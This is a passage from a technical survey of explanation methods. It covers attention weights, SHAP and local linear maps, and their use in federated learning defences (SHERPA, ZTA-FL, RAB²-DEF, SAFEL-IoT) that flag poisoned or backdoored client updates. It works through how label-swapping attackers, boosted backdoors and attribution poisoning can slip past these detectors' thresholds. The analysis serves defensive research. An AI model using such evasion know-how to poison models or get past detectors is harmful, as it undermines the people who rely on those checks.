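Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the hidden states by importance, whatever information those states contain. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten possible labels. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and checked whether the label changed. Removing the hidden state with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but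 the label stayed the same in the vast majority of cases.

They then removed hidden states in order of attention weight until the label changed, and repeated the test in order of the gradient with respect to each weight. With a good ranking, the label should change after few removals. In 10 of the 16 classifiers with encoders, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

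Without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, and multiplying the two often did better still. The two-layer example suggests why. The gradient with respect to a layer's attention weight is that layer's evidence, so multiplying it by the weight gives the layer's contribution to the score.

### The reply to Jain and Wallace

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen alternative weights separately for each text. A real network computes its weights with the same parameters for every text, so it might never produce those alternatives. They also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

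They first checked whether the classifiers needed attention at all. On six tasks, they trained versions that weighted all words equally and compared F1, a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On three tasks, F1 hardly fell, going from 0.964 to 0.960 for news articles, for instance. Shuffling the weights of such a classifier reveals little, because it barely used them. For diabetes, however, equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706.

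Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained the classifiers from different random starting points. In summaries without a diabetes diagnosis, the weights varied considerably between training runs, which makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising. But this variation is also a problem for using weights as reasons, because the weights of two equally accurate detectors could point to different reasons for the same flag.

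To answer their own objection, they trained complete networks to imitate the original outputs while using different attention weights. The networks succeeded, but their weights could not differ from the originals as much as when Jain and Wallace chose weights separately for each text. On IMDb, one such network reached an F1 of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original.

Finally, they gave weights from several sources to a simpler model that processes each word separately. Weights that identify important words should help this model too. The table shows its F1 scores on four tasks, including a second medical task (telling chronic from acute anaemia) and one using short film-review sentences.

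| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to use different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every task, so they are not arbitrary. The alternative weights did much worse except on anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that the alternative weights for that task had stayed closer to the originals.

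The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a decision depends on whether people want plausible or faithful explanations, and they caution against treating it as the only correct explanation. Their results with a simpler model show that the weights contain useful information about words in general. But a hospital that asks why the server flagged its update needs to know what that particular decision depended on, so the objections of Jain and Wallace and of Serrano and Smith still apply.

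### Later work and transformers

Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, found that the pattern of weights can itself carry information that later parts of the network use, which is another reason for caution. A detector might learn to put most of its weight on the first layer for suspicious clients and on the last layer for honest ones. The later parts could then use this pattern to tell the clients apart, even if the first layer contained nothing suspicious.

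*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions whether attention-based explanations are needed at all, since other methods exist specifically to measure how much each input mattered. Attention may also be a poor way to win people's trust. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) ran an extensive study with human participants on tasks where attention agreed well with other importance measures, and still concluded that attention was ineffective as an explanation for increasing trust and reliance.

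Attention weights are even harder to interpret in transformers, the networks behind current language models, because transformers have many layers of attention. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) points out that information from different words mixes as it passes through these layers, so it is unclear whether a vector in a late layer still represents one particular word. The encoder that turned evidence of 4 and 0 into 2 and 2 caused the same problem on a small scale.

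Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, directly changed the attention of small language models by adding a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the softmax. At the strongest setting, attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. This had no measurable benefit in GPT-2 or the smaller of two LLaMA models, and the larger one showed early signs of harm. In a fourth model, OPT-1.3B, gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

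Yet some of these words affected the model's predictions. Dangal and Shakya replaced prepositions in OPT-1.3B's input with a neutral token, and this usually harmed its predictions more than replacing the same number of content words did. They conclude that such words contribute through what the model computes in their hidden states rather than through the amount of attention they receive.

This evidence has limits. The largest model had only 3.2 billion parameters, the LLaMA tests used two random seeds each, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only over short distances. They also tested the effect of attention in general, not whether it explains an individual decision.

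*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) comes closer to single decisions by comparing a language model's failures and successes at obeying an instruction not to use a certain word. Among the cases where most failures occurred, average attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both. These averages could hide differences between individual parts of the model, but on their own they would not help explain why the model disobeyed.

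Some researchers therefore combine attention with other information. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes a method that sets negative gradients to zero, then multiplies attention weights by their gradients. This is close to the product that worked well for Serrano and Smith. But in the example where a layer had a weight of 0.7 and evidence of −1, the 2025 method would give a contribution of zero and omit the evidence in the client's favour.

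### SAFEL-IoT: root causes in sensor data

*SAFEL-IoT* (2025) presents attention as part of a system for finding the root causes of anomalies in factories. Its clients are industrial devices that train a shared model to recognise faults from sensor readings such as pressure and flow rate. The system explains the model's output with SHAP, a method that divides an output among the input features, and then uses attention to combine the SHAP values from different moments:

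$$\phi_i = \sum_t \gamma_t\,\phi_{i,t}$$

Here $\phi_{i,t}$ is the SHAP value of sensor $i$ at time $t$, and $\gamma_t$ is the attention weight for that time. An engineer might learn from the result that vibration was the main sign of a fault, as it was in the reported tests. The result explains an alarm about a machine, but not why a client's update should be distrusted.

The formula is also a weighted average, like the one in the two-layer example. If vibration has a SHAP value of 2 at each of two moments, weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both give 2. An engineer who inferred from the weights that the fault began at the first moment could be wrong.

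The server weights clients by a separate calculation. It measures how far each client's model is from the previous shared model, using cosine similarity or ordinary distance, and applies a softmax so that more distant models count less. A client therefore gets a low weight because its model was further from the shared model than the others were, and temporal attention isn't needed to explain this.

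*SAFEL-IoT* nevertheless credits temporal attention with isolating noisy client updates during an attack. Its equations don't support this, because the temporal weights come from sensor data and aren't used to calculate client weights. The distance measure is more likely to be what isolates the noisy updates.

The evaluation scores explanations by their average squared difference from experts' labels. The reported error is 0.15, compared with 0.24 for LIME and 0.22 for layer-wise relevance propagation, two other explanation methods. This measures whether experts would agree with an explanation, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. If the model had detected a fault from a pressure reading, an explanation that named vibration could still match the experts' label. The article describes no test that removes the highlighted readings or changes the attention weights to see whether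 the alarm persists.

Some of the article's other evidence is hard to assess. It reports 92% agreement with experts in a pilot at a semiconductor factory, but elsewhere describes the pilot as only planned. It also gives the system's false positive rate as 0.11 in one comparison and 0.04 in another.

### From words to client updates

The arithmetic of the two-layer example applies to any detector that averages evidence with attention weights, and so does the problem of encoders that mix layers. A detector's designers can check for this mixing without running an experiment.

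The measured results are harder to apply here, because the experiments used text rather than client updates. A film review may contain hundreds of words, many of which express the same opinion, while a small image classifier may have only ten layers. The type of attack probably matters too. A client that multiplies its whole update by ten changes every layer by the same factor, so the evidence may be similar across layers and the attention weights may mean little. Wan and Chen mention backdoors that alter only a very small region of the model. In that case, one layer might hold nearly all the evidence, as the decisive words do in the diabetes summaries, and attention might identify it correctly.

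Clients can also be hostile, whereas the texts in the experiments were not written to manipulate the attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter changed the network and kept the texts fixed, but an attacker in federated learning can change its update and usually not the detector. The experiments therefore don't show whether a client could design an update that draws the detector's attention to a harmless layer.

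Developers could adapt the 2019 tests to answer these questions. They could train a version of the detector with equal weights for all layers. If it flags clients just as accurately, the learned weights are unlikely to explain much. They could also retrain the detector from several starting points and check whether the same layer gets the highest weight for the same flagged client.

The server could test an individual flag by setting the largest attention weight to zero, rescaling the rest and computing the score again. In the example with evidence of 2 in both layers, the score stays at 2 and the client remains flagged, so the layer with the largest weight was not necessary for the flag. With evidence of 2 and 1 and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, removing the first layer lowers the score from 1.9 to 1, and the client is no longer flagged. The server could then truthfully tell the client that the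 detector would not have flagged it without the first layer.

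## Shapley attributions of client models

Removing one input at a time is a poor way to divide responsibility for a score. In the example where both layers had an evidence value of 2, this method would give neither layer any credit, although together they produced the whole score.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, solves this by adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one adds. If the score is 0 with no layers, whichever layer comes first raises it to 2 and the other adds nothing, so each layer gets a Shapley value of 1.

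Some defences compute Shapley values for the model a client has trained, rather than for the client's anomaly score. The values show which parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image, the model relies on. The assumption is that honest clients' models rely on much the same pixels, while a poisoned model relies on different ones.

### Dividing an output among features

Suppose a model estimates the probability of a disease from two features, A and B. Its output is 0.1 with neither feature, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. There are two orders in which to add them:

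| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Feature A alone adds 0.4 to the output, feature B alone adds 0.2, and the two together add 0.8, which is 0.2 more than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley value splits this extra 0.2 equally, so the attributions are 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. These sum to 0.8, the total change in the output, as Shapley values always do.

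For a set of features $F$, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Here $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, and the fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly those features come before $i$.

This sum has too many terms to compute directly for an image. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features and therefore about $10^{236}$ subsets. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, is a family of methods that approximate the result. One version, the gradient explainer, moves gradually from a background example towards the real image, measures how strongly the output reacts to each pixel along the way, and multiplies that by how much the pixel changed. It then averages the results over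 many background examples.

A neural network can't run with pixels missing, so SHAP fills in "absent" pixels with values from background examples. The choice of background affects the attributions. For example, a 3 differs from an 8 mainly in the strokes it lacks. If the background is a black image, the black pixels where those strokes would be don't change when SHAP replaces them, so they get an attribution of zero. If the background consists of real digits, the same pixels can get large attributions. A server that reports attributions should therefore also report which background it used.

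### From MOAT to SHERPA

MOAT (Manna, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2021) was an early use of SHAP to defend against poisoning. The server computes SHAP values for every client's model and converts them to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a value lies from the group's mean. It flags clients whose z-scores pass a threshold.

In *SHERPA*, Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues (2024) kept the SHAP values but replaced the threshold on z-scores with clustering. They argued that a suitable threshold is hard to choose in advance and varies with the dataset.

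They also argue for examining what a model does instead of comparing parameters directly, because very different parameters can produce the same outputs. This claim is correct, but their derivation is unconvincing. It makes one layer a multiple of another, and multiplying by a positive number leaves cosine similarity at exactly 1. A better example is a small network with two internal units, one that reacts to the first pixel and one to the second, so that its first layer has the weights (1, 0, 0, 1). If the two units trade places, along with their connections to the output, the weights become (0, 1, 1, 0). The cosine similarity between the two lists is 0, although the networks give identical outputs. Such a drastic case is unlikely within one federated round, because all clients start from the same parameters.

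Conversely, an attacker can copy an honest model and alter only its last layer. Most of the parameters then match, so the overall similarity is high, but the predictions are wrong.

SHERPA works in four steps:

1. The server takes one or more samples from its reference data and computes SHAP values for every client and every class. With ten clients, ten classes and one image, this gives 100 lists of 784 numbers. Each list describes which pixels push one client's model towards or away from one class.
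2. It groups these lists with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that looks for dense groups and doesn't need to know in advance how many there are.
3. It checks whether all the lists in each cluster belong to the same class. A list gets one suspicion point if its class conflicts with the label the server assigns to the cluster.
4. It adds up each client's points, excludes the clients whose totals reach the average, and reduces the weight of the others in proportion to their points.

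HDBSCAN separates isolated points from dense groups by adjusting the distances between them. A point's core distance is the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. The adjusted distance between two points is the largest of their two core distances and the ordinary distance between them. Suppose client b is in a dense group and has a core distance of 1, while client c is 2 away from b and has a core distance of 4. The adjusted distance between them is 4, so c becomes easier to separate from the group. HDBSCAN labels points that fit no group as outliers, and SHERPA treats all outliers as one cluster.

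The server can take its reference samples from the data it used to train the first version of the shared model. Sandeepa and colleagues also suggest generated data or, failing that, a vector of zeros. A vector of zeros would need a different background, since comparing an all-black image with a black background gives every pixel an attribution of zero.

### Two worked rounds

Suppose there are ten clients, ten digit classes and one reference image, and three of the clients are attackers who label all their training images at random. The seven honest clients learn similar features for each digit, so their lists form ten clusters, one per class, with seven lists in each. A model trained on random labels can't tell the digits apart, so its lists for the ten classes look much alike. In Sandeepa and colleagues' plots of this attack, all the attackers' lists fall in one cluster.

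That cluster contains 30 lists from ten classes. Each list earns its client one point, so each attacker scores 10 and each honest client scores 0. The average across the ten clients is 30/10, or 3. The server removes the three attackers and keeps everyone else.

This would still work if most clients were hostile. With eight attackers, the average would be 8, and each attacker would still score 10. Krum and many other defences treat the largest group as honest, but SHERPA looks for internally inconsistent clusters, so being in the majority doesn't help the attackers. However, the two honest clients' lists would have to form a separate cluster for each class, which depends on whether the minimum cluster size set by an engineer allows clusters of two.

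Now suppose that the three attackers only swap the labels 1 and 7. Their models have learned to call a one "seven", so their lists for class 7 resemble the honest clients' lists for class 1, and the other way round. Two clusters are now mixed:

| Cluster | Lists from honest clients | Lists from attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped like a one | 7 labelled "1" | 3 labelled "7" |
| Shaped like a seven | 7 labelled "7" | 3 labelled "1" |

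A person would pick out the three odd lists in each cluster, but the printed pseudocode gives every list in the cluster a point. When a cluster contains more than one class, the pseudocode sets its label to −1, which matches no real class. Each of the ten clients has one list in each mixed cluster, so each scores 2. The average is also 2, and the pseudocode removes every client whose score is at least the average, so it removes all ten.

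The prose describes the rule slightly differently, as removing clients that *exceed* the average. Under that rule, the server would remove nobody and reduce every client's weight by the same 20%, so the attackers would keep their full share of influence.

A majority rule would fix this example. If each cluster took the label that most of its lists carry, the three attackers would score 2, the honest clients would score 0, and the average would be 0.6. The pseudocode's name for this step refers to a "significant" label, which suggests that such a rule may have been intended. But neither the main text nor the appendices contain one, and the deposit of *SHERPA* (2024) on Zenodo, a public research archive, contains the article but no code.

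The experiments probably didn't run the pseudocode as printed. In a round where all clients are honest and score 0, the average is also 0, and the pseudocode would again remove everyone. The pseudocode also doesn't rescale the remaining weights after removing clients. Since SHERPA averages whole models, removing half of a group of equal clients would halve every parameter of the shared model. Sandeepa and colleagues report good accuracy, so neither can have happened in their tests. The method as published therefore fails on swapped labels, but the software they used may not.

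A majority rule could also remove honest clients. If six of the ten clients swapped the two labels, their version would become the majority in both clusters, and the server would remove the other four clients, which are honest. SHERPA's tolerance for hostile majorities depends on the attackers contradicting one another or themselves, as they do when their labels are random.

Honest clients can be caught in the same way. Suppose a specialist hospital's model relies on different features from the others, so HDBSCAN puts several of its lists in the outlier cluster. Their different classes count as a conflict there, and the hospital gets a point for each. If it is the only client with any points, the server will exclude it, because the threshold is the average. The threshold in Li and colleagues' 2020 autoencoder has the same flaw.

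### Detection results

Sandeepa and colleagues tested SHERPA on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion (clothing), and two network traffic datasets, NSL-KDD and 5G-NIDD. On the traffic datasets, the model separated normal traffic from one kind of attack. Twenty clients trained for 20 rounds, ten of them with random labels. The server had one reference image for each image dataset and ten reference samples for each traffic dataset.

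| Dataset | Attackers flagged | Honest clients flagged | Model accuracy, no defence | Model accuracy with SHERPA | Model accuracy, no attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.0% | 0% | 76.9% | 87.3% | 87.5% |
| Fashion | 92.0% | 6.0% | 66.6% | 70.8% | 71.4% |
| NSL-KDD | 98.0% | 24.4% | 93.8% | 95.3% | 95.7% |
| 5G-NIDD | 86.0% | 16.4% | 92.6% | 98.9% | 99.4% |

On NSL-KDD, the server wrongly flagged almost a quarter of honest clients, yet the shared model lost only 0.4 points compared with a federation without attackers. This would be expected if the honest clients had similar data, because the remaining clients could then make up for those the server excluded. Sandeepa and colleagues report no test with deliberately uneven client data. Excluding a hospital could do far more harm in Malkani's federations. In a larger federation of 100 clients, the server again wrongly flagged 24.4%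 of honest clients on NSL-KDD, and the share of attackers it caught fell to 88%.

The main result comes from a separate comparison on MNIST, also with 20 clients. With 10%, 30% and 50% attackers, SHERPA classified every client correctly. With 80% attackers, its detection accuracy was 98%: it caught all the attackers and wrongly flagged 10% of the honest clients. A detector that flagged everyone would reach 80% accuracy in that setting, so the low rate of wrongly flagged honest clients is more informative. MOAT reached 66% and Multi-Krum 60%. These baseline figures come from a paper proposing a competing method, and MOAT's 43% in the test with equal numbers of attackers and honest clients is worse than random guessing, which may be due more to how its threshold was set than to SHAP values.

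The number of reference samples also matters a lot, particularly with only two classes. Sandeepa and colleagues trained a model on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to classify faces as male or female. With one reference photograph, detection accuracy was 56%, and the server flagged 45.7% of honest clients. With five, accuracy rose to 94%, and the share of honest clients flagged fell to 8.6%. According to the article, half of the ten clients were attackers, but the published rates produce accuracies of 56% and 94% only if there were three. In that case, flagging no one would have been 70% accurate, which is better than SHERPA's 56% with one photograph.

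The properties of Shapley values help explain why a single sample is so weak here. If a model's two outputs are probabilities, they add up to one, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount. In the disease example, the attributions for "no disease" are −0.5 and −0.3, which are the attributions for "disease" with the signs reversed. The second class therefore adds no independent evidence, and ten clients with one photograph give HDBSCAN only ten distinct lists and their negatives. On MNIST, which has ten classes, two images were enough for 99.3% accuracy, up from 92.3% with one.

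Using more reference samples takes longer. On MNIST, the computation took 0.5 seconds with one reference image and 5.1 seconds with ten. For a federation of 20 clients, the defence took 16 seconds per round on MNIST and 1.3 seconds on NSL-KDD, which has far fewer features. The time grew in proportion to the number of clients. This is slow compared with a distance calculation, but it runs on the server, and Sandeepa and colleagues point out that the server can examine the updates that arrive early while it waits for the rest.

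Tests by other researchers have been less favourable. In *FedLAD*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested SHERPA and four other baselines against an attack that swaps two labels, the same attack that causes trouble in the worked example. They divided the data unevenly among ten clients, made 20% to 80% of them attackers, and trained on two photograph datasets and one of news articles. SHERPA was the worst of the baselines at stopping the attack, and all five failed once attackers were in the majority. The 80% result came from a different dataset and apparently a different attack, so these tests don't contradict it, but they do show that it doesn't hold in general.

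Xiong and colleagues suggest that SHAP's sampling misses important features. The rule for mixed clusters is another possible cause, but they don't describe how they implemented it. Their comparison also needs some caution, because they were promoting a rival defence and it is unclear why that defence did so well. It discards any client model that is an exact linear combination of the others. Ten separately trained networks with millions of parameters would almost never meet that condition, so the defence should usually discard nothing.

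### How far SHERPA justifies a flag

Sandeepa and colleagues present better justification for excluding clients as a main advantage of their method, SHERPA. They support this with example heat maps of SHAP values for selected clients, two-dimensional plots of the clusters, and a table in which they rate SHERPA "high" on justifying exclusions and five earlier defences "low". They cite earlier research in which SHAP helped people make accurate decisions quickly, but they didn't show their own explanations to anyone who had to decide about a flagged client. The conference reviewers listed the explanations as a reason to accept the article, but their endorsement is not a further test of the idea.

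One advantage of SHERPA is that its flags depend on the attributions, so the server can use them to explain a flag exactly. Many other systems compute an explanation after the decision, from information that the decision never used. In the label-swapping example, the server could tell an attacker, "Your model's attributions for 'seven' lie in the same cluster as most other clients' attributions for 'one'." This explanation is true, and a reader can understand it without knowing anything about the parameters. A full account would also include the reference image, the clustering settings and the average score in that round.

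The heat maps explain a flag less exactly. In one of the published examples, a region of a handwritten 3 has high importance for an honest model but not for a poisoned one. That region may not have caused the flag, although a reviewer could easily conclude that it did. HDBSCAN compares all 784 pixels at once and takes other clients into account, so the flag might have depended mostly on small differences elsewhere. SHERPA uses SHAP to explain the client's model but has no method for explaining the clustering. The server could test whether the region was decisive by replacing the flagged client's SHAP values there with an honest client's and clustering again.

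A heat map also depends on the chosen image. In another example, the attacker relabelled everything as 3. When the server examined this client's model with an image of a 3, the heat map looked much like an honest client's, but with an image of a 6, the attributions were scattered. A reviewer who saw only the first map would have no reason to distrust the client. A backdoor can also go unnoticed if its trigger is missing from the reference images, and Sandeepa and colleagues tested detection only on manipulated labels.

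Their attackers also made no effort to hide. They trained on entirely random labels, which makes them much easier to detect than the attacker that Bhagoji and colleagues studied. That attacker wanted a narrow change and tried to keep its update inconspicuous, and Bhagoji and colleagues could barely tell its visual explanations from an honest client's.

Some attackers may target the explanations. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) describes attribution poisoning, in which hostile clients leave most labels intact but add training examples with altered features to make the shared model rely more on those features. If clients report their own attributions, they can also falsify the reports. SHERPA prevents false reports because its server computes the attributions, but poisoning changes the model, so the server would correctly compute the attributions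 that the attackers had trained the model to produce.

The clusters can distinguish random labels from a swap of two particular classes, which is useful for repairing the damage. Sandeepa and colleagues also claim that their method can reveal a poisoner's intentions, but the clusters can't show intent, because an accidental swap would produce the same two mixed clusters.

### Unstable attributions in ZTA-FL

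SHERPA compares clients with each other within one round. A later system looks for attributions that have moved away from a reference. Singh, Roy and So (2025), in *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems*, propose ZTA-FL for industrial devices that jointly train a model to detect network intrusions. A regional server computes a list of SHAP values $\phi_i$ for each client and compares it with a reference list $\phi_{\text{ref}}$:

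$$s_i = 1 - \frac{\lVert \phi_i - \phi_{\text{ref}} \rVert}{\lVert \phi_{\text{ref}} \rVert + \varepsilon}$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ only prevents division by zero. A stability score of 1 means that the attributions match the reference exactly. If the reference is (0.5, 0.3), as in the disease example, a client with attributions of (0.45, 0.34) scores 0.89 and a client with (0.20, 0.45) scores 0.42.

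These are the averages that Singh and colleagues report, 0.89 for honest clients and 0.42 for attackers. They promised to release their code once the paper was accepted, so for now their own report is the only evidence for the figures.

The paper doesn't define the reference list precisely, but it describes the score as measuring how far a client has moved from its own earlier state. If so, the score could be less likely than SHERPA to flag specialist clients, because a hospital with unusual patients may be consistent from one round to the next. An attacker that had poisoned its data from the beginning might also be consistent, so the score could miss it.

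The server flags a client if its stability is more than two standard deviations below the mean. Whether this can work depends on whose scores go into the mean and the standard deviation. Suppose the server uses all the clients in the round, and every client has exactly its group's average score:

| Share of attackers | Mean | Standard deviation | Cut-off | Attackers at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
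| 10% | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.56 | flagged |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.32 | not flagged |

With more attackers, the mean score falls and the spread grows, and both lower the cut-off. However the scores are distributed, fewer than one fifth of them can lie more than two standard deviations below their mean, so with 30 attackers among 100 clients, at least 11 would go unflagged. Singh and colleagues' proof that the rule detects attackers uses the spread of honest clients' scores alone, which the server can't compute without already knowing which clients are honest.

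Even so, Singh and colleagues report that the model kept an accuracy of 93.2% on one dataset when 30% of clients flipped labels, compared with 67.8% for plain averaging. Adding the SHAP-based step without the system's other protections already raised accuracy to 91.4%. But besides flagging clients, that step weights each remaining client by its stability, its model's accuracy on validation data and the square root of its number of examples. A poisoned model that performs badly on validation data would lose weight even if the server ignored SHAP, and they don't report a test that separates the two effects.

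The attributions may also be hard to interpret. Before training, Singh and colleagues use PCA to reduce each record of network traffic to 40 components, each a combination of the original measurements. The attributions might show that a client's model suddenly relies on component 12. An engineer would have to trace that component back to measurements such as packet size or connection time before using it to explain why the client's update was flagged.

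In the most uneven setting tested, where each client had data from only one class, the server wrongly flagged 8.2% of honest clients. In another test, attackers who knew about the detector kept their attributions stable, which reduced the damage they could do but did not prevent it.

A wrong flag has lasting effects in this system. Each client has a trust score between 0 and 1. A flag halves the score, and the server quarantines any client below 0.6, so one flag quarantines even a client with a score of 1. To return, the client must pass five consecutive attestations, in which a security chip proves that the device is running approved software. An honest client with unusual data would pass them and could then be flagged again for the same reason. An attacker that had only changed its labels might also pass, because its software was never altered.

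## Local linear explanations and heat maps compared across clients

Several defences use simpler methods than Shapley values to map the pixels that each client's model relies on, then flag clients whose maps differ from the rest. How well a map can explain a flag depends on how the defence compares the maps.

### Fitting a linear model around one input

A local linear explanation replaces a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near a single input. The method makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a weighted sum to the results:

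$$f(x) \approx b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

For an image, $x_i$ can indicate whether a small patch is visible. The weight $w_i$ estimates how much that patch raises the model's output for a class, and the weights together form an importance map.

In the disease example used for Shapley values, the output was 0.1 with neither feature, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. A linear model fitted equally to all four cases has weights of 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, the same as the Shapley values. But it misses every output by 0.05, because a weighted sum can't express the extra effect of having both features. If we fit it only to the case with both features and the two cases that lack one of them, it matches all three exactly, with weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The explanation therefore depends on which altered inputs the linear model is fitted to.

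Researchers judge these explanations by their fidelity, meaning how closely the linear model matches the original, and stability, meaning whether repeated runs give similar weights. *ABLE* (2025) is designed to improve both by fitting the linear model to pairs of altered inputs, with one input on each side of the boundary where the original model's label changes.

### How RAB²-DEF compares clients

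In *RAB²-DEF* (preprint 2024, journal version 2026), Rodríguez-Barroso, Luzón and Herrera use local linear explanations to decide which clients to exclude. Their earlier defence, DDaBA, ranked clients by the accuracy of their models on the server's data. That method struggles to detect backdoors, which barely affect accuracy, and penalises honest clients whose models are inaccurate because their data is skewed.

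In the new defence, the server computes an importance map for every client's model on every image in its reference data. It then measures how similar each client's maps are to the other clients' maps:

$$f_i = \sum_v \underset{j}{\operatorname{avg}}\, \cos(A_{i,v}, A_{j,v})$$

Here $A_{i,v}$ is client $i$'s importance map for image $v$. The server computes each client's anomaly score by subtracting its total $f_i$ from the highest total in the round, $X_i = \max_j f_j - f_i$. A client whose maps resemble everyone else's has a score near zero.

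Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues assume that the gaps follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare. The probability that a gap exceeds $x$ is then $e^{-\lambda x}$, where $\lambda$ is one divided by the mean gap. The lower quartile of this distribution is $\ln(4/3)/\lambda$ and the upper quartile is $\ln 4/\lambda$, so the interquartile range, the distance between them, is $\ln 3/\lambda$. The server excludes clients that lie at least 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile, a common rule of thumb for outliers. The cut-off is

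$$\frac{\ln 4 + 1.5 \ln 3}{\lambda} \approx 3.03 \times \text{mean gap}$$

The probability that an honest client exceeds it is

$$e^{-(\ln 4 + 1.5\ln 3)} = \frac{1}{4 \times 3^{1.5}} \approx 0.048$$

If honest clients follow the assumed distribution, the server excludes about 1 in 21 of them (4.8%) in every round. If the data were normally distributed, the same rule would exclude only about 0.35% at the upper end. If rounds were independent, a given honest client would have a 63% chance of being excluded at least once in 20 rounds. A specialist hospital would probably fare worse, because its maps differ from other clients' maps in every round.

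Unlike the mean-error rule in Li and colleagues' 2020 autoencoder, this rule doesn't have to exclude anyone. But because gaps can't be negative, at most 33% of clients can have a gap of 3.03 times the mean or more, so if 40 of 100 clients are attackers, at least seven will escape exclusion. In a federation of three hospitals, the server can never exclude anyone, because a hospital's gap is at most three times the mean, even when the other two gaps are zero.

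Attackers also raise the cut-off for everyone else. Suppose a round has 20 honest clients with a mean gap of 0.10, and one of them is a specialist hospital with a gap of 0.40. The cut-off is 0.30, so the server excludes the hospital. If four attackers join, each with a gap of 0.80, and the other gaps stay the same, the mean rises to 0.22 and the cut-off to 0.66. The server then excludes the attackers and keeps the hospital. As with attention weights, the decision about the hospital changes although its model doesn't.

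The server also gives the most typical clients twice the weight of the other remaining clients. These are the clients with gaps below $\ln(10/9)/\lambda$, the closest tenth under the assumed distribution. A specialist hospital that avoids exclusion will therefore usually have half the influence of a hospital in that group.

### Attackers and honest clients with skewed data

The preprint reports tests on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. The server held 8,000 reference digits, or 2,000 reference images for each of the other datasets, much more than in the SHERPA tests. Some attackers changed their labels at random, others submitted random model weights, and others inserted a backdoor triggered by a small cross or white square. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, with exclusions given as averages per round. There appear to have been five attackers and five honest clients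 with skewed data.

| Attack | Attackers excluded, DDaBA | Attackers excluded, RAB²-DEF | Skewed honest clients excluded, DDaBA | Skewed honest clients excluded, RAB²-DEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 4.92 | 4.92 | 1.03 | 0.15 |
| Random weights | 4.96 | 4.96 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Backdoor | 3.39 | 4.18 | 1.72 | 0.31 |

RAB²-DEF excluded far fewer honest clients with skewed data than DDaBA did, without missing more attackers. On the digits dataset, it was slightly worse than DDaBA at finding clients with random labels (4.43 against 4.92). Its worst round for honest clients was on the clothing dataset, where it excluded three with skewed data.

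These figures support the claim that comparing explanations is fairer than comparing accuracy, but Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues don't describe how they skewed the clients' data, so the clients may have been much less unusual than a hospital for rare diseases. They also don't count exclusions among ordinary honest clients or test the defence without attackers. Since attackers raise the cut-off, the error rate for honest clients could be higher in a round with no attackers.

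With random labels on CIFAR-10, the shared model's accuracy was 85.1% under RAB²-DEF, 85.0% under DDaBA and 14.4% under plain averaging. The backdoor worked on 99% of triggered images under plain averaging, 28.9% under DDaBA and 0.9% under RAB²-DEF. Robust Learning Rate, a defence designed for backdoors, also reduced the figure to about 1%, but the model's ordinary accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 86.0% under RAB²-DEF.

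The backdoor result is surprising because the server's images contained no triggers, and a backdoor should have little effect on such images. One possible reason is boosting, which Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues describe as part of such attacks. Boosting greatly enlarges a client's update, which could make the model behave strangely on ordinary images too. If so, the maps may have shown the effect of boosting rather than of the backdoor, and a client that inserted its backdoor without boosting would be harder to find.

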